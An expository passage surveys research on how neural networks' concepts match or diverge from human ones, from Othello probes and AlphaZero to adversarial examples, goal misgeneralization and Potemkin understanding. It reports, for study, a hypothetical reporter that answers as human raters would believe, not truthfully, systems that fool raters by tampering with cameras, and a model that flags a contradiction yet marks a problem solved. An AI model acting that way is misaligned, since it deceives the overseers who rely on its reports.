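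AlphaZero and human players also share the goal of winning. Looking at photographs has no comparable goal, and a network could learn a great deal about them without needing the categories that matter to people. The chess results therefore show that a network can learn human concepts without human examples when it shares the rules and the goal with people, but not that the natural world would lead any learner to those concepts. A better test would use games with randomly generated rules, which people and networks would both learn from scratch.

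### Black and white, or mine and yours

Even in a simple game, researchers can look for the wrong concept. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The model received only the moves, not the board.

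Li and colleagues tested whether the model nevertheless kept track of which squares were black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear ones recovered the board accurately. The model seemed to represent the board in a complicated way.

Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found a simpler explanation, which is that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this is the more natural choice because a player needs to know whose discs are whose, not their colours, to work out which moves are legal. With these categories, linear probes were 90.8% accurate at the first layer tested and 99.5% at the later ones.

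A little algebra shows why the original linear probes had trouble. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then the product $mt$, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. If the model stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe can compute only

$$am+bt+d.$$

The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. But the probe's average output is $d$ in both cases, whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so it can't separate the colours. A non-linear probe can separate them by multiplying $m$ by $t$.

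If Li and colleagues had stopped at the linear probes, they might have concluded that the model had no concept of the board. The model's concepts, "mine" and "yours", are ordinary human ones, but the researchers had tested a different pair. AlphaZero couldn't have caused this confusion, because its designers always present the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

The Othello evidence is also stronger than the AlphaZero evidence in one respect. Nanda and colleagues could control the model's behaviour by adding and subtracting vectors that represent the state of the board, so the model uses this information. The evidence also comes from more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

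### Finding concepts absent from human games

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised him and the commentators. Move 37, as it became known, suggested that a machine might have useful concepts that people lack, and researchers can't find such concepts by probing for known ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts in chess. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since any concept behind the disagreement was probably one that the network learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They assumed that a concept is a direction $v$ in the network's representation, and that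 the preferred line contains more of it. They therefore looked for the vector that minimises

$$\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's vectors at the same point in the preferred and rejected lines. (A vector of zeros satisfies this as written, so in practice the inequality needs a margin.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

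Most vectors found this way are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students learned the remaining concepts faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. However, students trained on the examples also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the examples may partly have been better training examples for chess in general.

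The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took the network's vectors for positions from grandmasters' games and found the main directions along which these varied, $u_1^{h},\dots,u_k^{h}$. They did the same for AlphaZero's games to get $u_1^{a},\dots,u_k^{a}$. A concept's novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2,$$

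which is positive if AlphaZero's games allow a better reconstruction of the concept than human games do. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, and this removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

The novelty score measures what is unusual in human games, which isn't quite the same as what people don't understand. Grandmasters may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's own games, which might make them easier to reconstruct from those games whether or not they are new to people.

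### Four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

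| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, and in one continuation this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. Each element of the plan is familiar to strong players, but the combination goes against their usual principles. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none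 of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, is too small to establish much about how well people learn such concepts. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small, because even the least variable set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and the average gain has a standard error of about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, instead of 7.

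A larger problem is the lack of a control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero without learning any particular concept, but think experienced champions are less susceptible to this because they already search for unobvious ideas. A better study would have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as the team did with the student networks. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the team had extracted.

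### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because they couldn't describe the concepts precisely in words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts and for human concepts that machines lack. A new word would be shorter than a full description and could be used alongside ordinary words. It would also reduce the risk that a familiar label, like that of the supposed "God" feature, makes a machine's concept seem more human than it is.

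One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, making the words unnecessary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that machines that surpass people will probably have more concepts that people lack. AlphaZero's declining agreement with Stockfish about threats is consistent with this, though the information may just have become harder to recover with a linear probe. Even if they are right, capable models could still converge with one another on concepts that no person has.

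Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim teach a language model a new word by adding one vector to its vocabulary and training only that vector. In one experiment, the Gemma model scored several of its own answers to each question, and the new word's vector was trained on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The word thus stood for Gemma's own notion of a good answer. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, which was consistent with its often scoring refusals lowest. The effect was modest, however. Answers meant to be extremely good averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 for those meant to be extremely bad.

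*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more thoroughly with seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the new word moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The word for long answers worked least well, at 36%.

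They then asked Gemma what the new words meant. To check its descriptions, they put each one into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. The descriptions achieved 83% of the intended change on average, although Gemma had never trained on definitions of the words. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and the first one Gemma offered achieved only 25%.

Gemma produced an unexpected synonym, "lack", for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It may not be completely alien, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. But it shows that a word can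 reliably affect two models in a way few people would predict.

Most of these experiments teach a machine a name for a human concept, which is the easier direction. Because the model's other weights stay fixed, the new word can draw only on abilities the model already has. Replacing a word with its description also tests whether the description works on the model, not whether a person reading it would understand the concept.

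### How far people can follow

Human and machine concepts can therefore also come to match when people learn the machine's concepts. The grandmasters are the best evidence for this, but their case was unusually favourable because they were among the strongest players alive and were learning concepts that had already passed a test of whether they could be taught. Most people would probably need to learn many intermediate ideas first, and some concepts may be too complex for anyone to learn.

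Teaching by example also raises the problem of Quine's rabbit again. Four solved puzzles are compatible with many different concepts, so a grandmaster could find AlphaZero's move in the next puzzle and still have a different concept from AlphaZero's. More puzzles would narrow the possibilities, particularly if they included borderline cases.

In chess, people can check whether an unfamiliar idea works by playing it out. If a model used an unfamiliar concept to assess a medical treatment, doctors might have to wait years for the results, and if it used one to judge what is fair, people might never agree on a test. In either case, people would have trouble telling whether the concept was worth learning or was a mistake.

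## Cases where a model's concept and the human concept come apart

A model's concept is more likely to mislead people when it seems familiar. The model may use an ordinary word correctly in every case they have checked, then apply it to something no person would.

### Texture instead of shape

In photographs, a cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together, so a network that learns to label photographs can rely on either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and four convolutional networks which of 16 categories each one showed. If $n_s$ answers name the shape and $n_t$ name the texture, the shape bias is

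$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The training photographs seem to matter more here than the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape bias rose to 81%. They also trained a network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and its top five predictions included the right label for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of redrawn ones. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using a whole outline.

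Later work has found serious problems with the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also applies the texture to the background, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the original study also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people agreed well about the shapes in these pictures (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29). People may have ignored some textures because they couldn't recognise them. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises anything. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names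 them in 80% and 20%.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of their accuracy people and networks kept. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces.

| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
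| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Overall shape (3 × 3 grid) | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 grid) | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and not on texture. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the manipulations aren't equally strong. By their measurements, the filter removed about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape information. Comparing people with networks within a row is fairer, since both saw the same pictures. The ResNet-50 with basic training depended more than people did on every cue, and most of all on local shape. The original claim that its concept of a cat differs from ours still holds, but "texture" is probably too simple a description of the difference.

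Newer models vary widely on the original test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87%, and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found 99% for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. Models that take both images and text averaged only 62–64% in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). A high shape bias also doesn't ensure that a model uses whole shapes as people do. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks and found that shape bias didn't fully explain how well they recognised objects from the arrangement of their parts. Models can still have difficulty recognising objects from outlines alone. In *BareBones* (2026), replacing pictures of intricate objects with silhouettes lowered accuracy from 79% to 55% for Qwen2-VL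 7B and from 70% to 39% for LLaVA 1.5 13B.

### Patterns that people can't see

Someone who knows how a network works can usually make it call a dog a cat by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network is often responding correctly to a real pattern rather than malfunctioning.

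They treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives each image a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

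To test whether useful but non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled to people. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, picked a random label such as "cat", altered the photograph imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and added it to the set with that label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Normal training gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

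A second version of the experiment gave each class a fixed wrong label instead of random labels, so that every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from what people can see would then call real dogs cats, but the networks still classified 43.7% and 64.4% of ordinary photographs correctly. The alterations may have added faint traces of visible cat features, but this result makes those traces unlikely to be the whole explanation for the networks' accuracy.

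The patterns therefore hold in photographs the network has never seen, and a network that uses them makes no mistake about the data. It is wrong only relative to human concepts, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon. This seems right, though a regularity in a set of photographs needn't be a fact about dogs. It could come from how people took or stored the pictures. It could also be something ordinary, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose.

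Other researchers dispute how much non-robust features explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use real patterns from those that exploit a weakness in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that the second kind may exist.

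*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also attributes adversarial examples to overlap between features stored in superposition. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises "cat" by $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$. This may be compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers had chosen which features were robust. Adversarial training, in which a network learns the correct labels of altered images, made the network drop exactly the non-robust features. A network with fewer features to store needs less overlap.

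### Images that only the model treats as alike

In an adversarial example, two images look the same to a person and different to the network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the reverse. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces almost the same activations in a network as a natural one. To make a metamer of a photograph $x$ for layer $\ell$, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to minimise

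$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x')-f_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert},$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the layer's activations and $x'$ is the adjusted image. Later layers receive only what this layer passes on, so they can't tell the two apart either. If the network ignores the same differences as people do, a person should still recognise a metamer of a bear as a bear.

People could often recognise metamers made from early layers. Those made from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people asked to sort them into 16 categories did little better than chance, although the networks classified them as confidently as the originals. The networks included those ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, which is another reason to distrust such scores. Networks that learned without labels and networks trained to recognise spoken words failed in the same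 way.

Texture can't explain the failure, because training on images redrawn in the styles of paintings made the metamers no easier to recognise. Adversarial training helped in every vision network tested, though people still couldn't recognise all the metamers from late layers. Training on random alterations of the same size didn't give the same benefit. But robustness itself doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In a large set of adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was only 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant.

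People were better at recognising a network's metamers when other networks could recognise them too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed this by generating metamers that matched an image in several networks at once. With a suitable procedure, these metamers could look natural when generated from late layers. What several networks share thus seems closer to human vision than what any one of them has learned.

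Failing this test may matter little for a network that only sorts holiday pictures, since people may never meet these images outside a laboratory and the network could still agree with them about every real photograph. The failure is more worrying if another program searches for whatever the network rates most highly, because the search can find images unlike any real photograph.

### Two goals that coincide in training

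In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a randomly generated level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin on the way.

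The agents picked up some coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random.

On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so training on them could not have taught the agent which was intended. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to seek the wall at the end, by giving some levels an end wall it could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it got there. One part of the agent chose moves, and another, the critic, predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two parts had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, the first going right and the critic reaching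 the wall.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The incentive to seek the coin was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of those levels, it loses only $0.02\times0.45$, or 0.9%, of the possible reward. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

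The repair is easy once someone notices which two concepts need separating, but a designer may miss this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so that levels which separate the goals get more weight. This works only if the pool of available levels includes some that separate them.

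In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training hadn't indicated whether the goal was yellow things or lines, and a person with the same experience might have made the same choice. Whether the choice was wrong therefore depends largely on what the designer intended.

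### True answers and acceptable ones

In CoinRun, the designers could see where the coin was. The problem is harder when the people who give the reward can't distinguish the two concepts themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond.

One part of the system, the predictor, receives the video so far and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. People add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases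 simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $v$ the video and plan that a person sees. At least two reporters would do well in this training:

$$\text{direct translator: } q\big(\tau(z)\big),\qquad \text{human simulator: } q\big(h(v)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ translates the predictor's state into human concepts, $h$ predicts what a person would believe after seeing $v$, and $q$ extracts the answer. In the simple cases, people's beliefs are true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

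Human labelling mistakes make the problem worse because training then favours the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator can match only 990. More cameras and more careful raters would reduce these mistakes, but a sufficiently capable system might still find plans that fool the raters.

Rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state can fail to rule out the simulator, which otherwise uses only the video and the plan. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers could then vary with the state without translating it.

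This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would simply translate, and their only objection is that nothing guarantees it. The outcome depends largely on which reporter is easier to learn, and so on how closely the predictor's concepts match ours. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the predictor already has a variable for the diamond's location, $\tau$ can be very simple. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, $\tau$ has to search for the diamond. If it uses concepts that no person has, $\tau$ may be far more complicated than a rough imitation of human judgment. Honest reporters would therefore be easier to train if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

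*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find directions in a model's vectors that track truth without labelling any internal states. This evidence shows that models contain relevant information, but not whether ordinary training would teach them to report it or to predict what human evaluators would believe. The paper proposes to train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it how good each one is, and then ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. But a model that simulates evaluators of varying skill would also fit this training. The method works only if the model extrapolates from better evaluators to the truth, rather than to an exceptionally careful person who can still be fooled.

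### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference is safe for people but not for language models. People misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake when defining, writing and recognising haikus, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

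*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* defines an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example or definition as valid or not. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after Potemkin's fake villages, if its interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on a keystone but not everywhere.

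Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, the failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

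The models were wrong about 27% of the time when recognising examples, but a casual reader would take the 0.55 to mean a higher error rate. Recognition was a yes-or-no task, so the study doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define these concepts can also apply them, but some economics students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and can't find one. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that no competent person would make. These examples are convincing, but they don't show how often people would fail the same questions. Some of the labels are also debatable, since experts had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum showed particular psychological biases.

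The study also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Even then, models often failed to get all ten further questions right. But a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time, so many people would fail this standard too.

Another test, which uses no human labels, had a model produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. On the same doubled scale, the rate of disagreement was 0.64 for GPT-4o but only 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. Mancoridis and colleagues interpret disagreement as a sign of conflicting concepts. It could equally mean that the model understands the concept but can't carry out the task. For example, GPT-4o recognised that its own poem didn't rhyme.

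*PotARCin* (2026) made the definitions easier to check by having models infer the rule behind a puzzle from a few demonstrations and write it as a program that researchers could run. When the program was correct but the model got another question about the rule wrong, the model's answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on another. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program, but it does rule out the possibility that the models consistently applied a mistaken rule.

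Some current models fail at a later step. They notice a problem but go ahead anyway, like the mushroom assistant that labels a mushroom poisonous and puts it in the soup. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers gave models a problem about a beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull, and included a gauge reading that contradicted the calculated result. GPT-6 Astra answered that it couldn't solve the problem. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction but still marked the problem as solved. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models noticed a possible fault in a falsified definition while reasoning but then accepted the definition.

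### Failures that a similarity score would miss

A good similarity score would detect part of the texture problem, because ordinary photographs include pairs of different kinds of things with similar surfaces. This is how researchers noticed the lizards placed among plants. But when shape and texture would give an image the same neighbours, the score is the same whichever one the network uses.

The score would miss adversarial examples and metamers because a normal test set doesn't contain any. For example, a late layer represents a bear and its metamer almost identically, while a person sees a bear and a patch of noise. Researchers could add such images to the test. Training models to match human similarity judgments might also prevent some of these errors, since AligNet made models more robust to photographs that often fool them.

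Adding images wouldn't reveal the other failures. An agent could represent coins as similar to one another and unlike walls, just as people do, and still run past the coins. In the diamond example, both reporters read the same predictor, so any score calculated from the predictor's vectors would be the same for the honest reporter and the misleading one. A model could place "haiku" close to "sonnet" and far from "hammer" without being able to count syllables.

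Researchers can detect these failures only in situations where the rival concepts lead to different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin in the middle of the level was enough. In the diamond example, they can stage only the kinds of tampering they have thought of.
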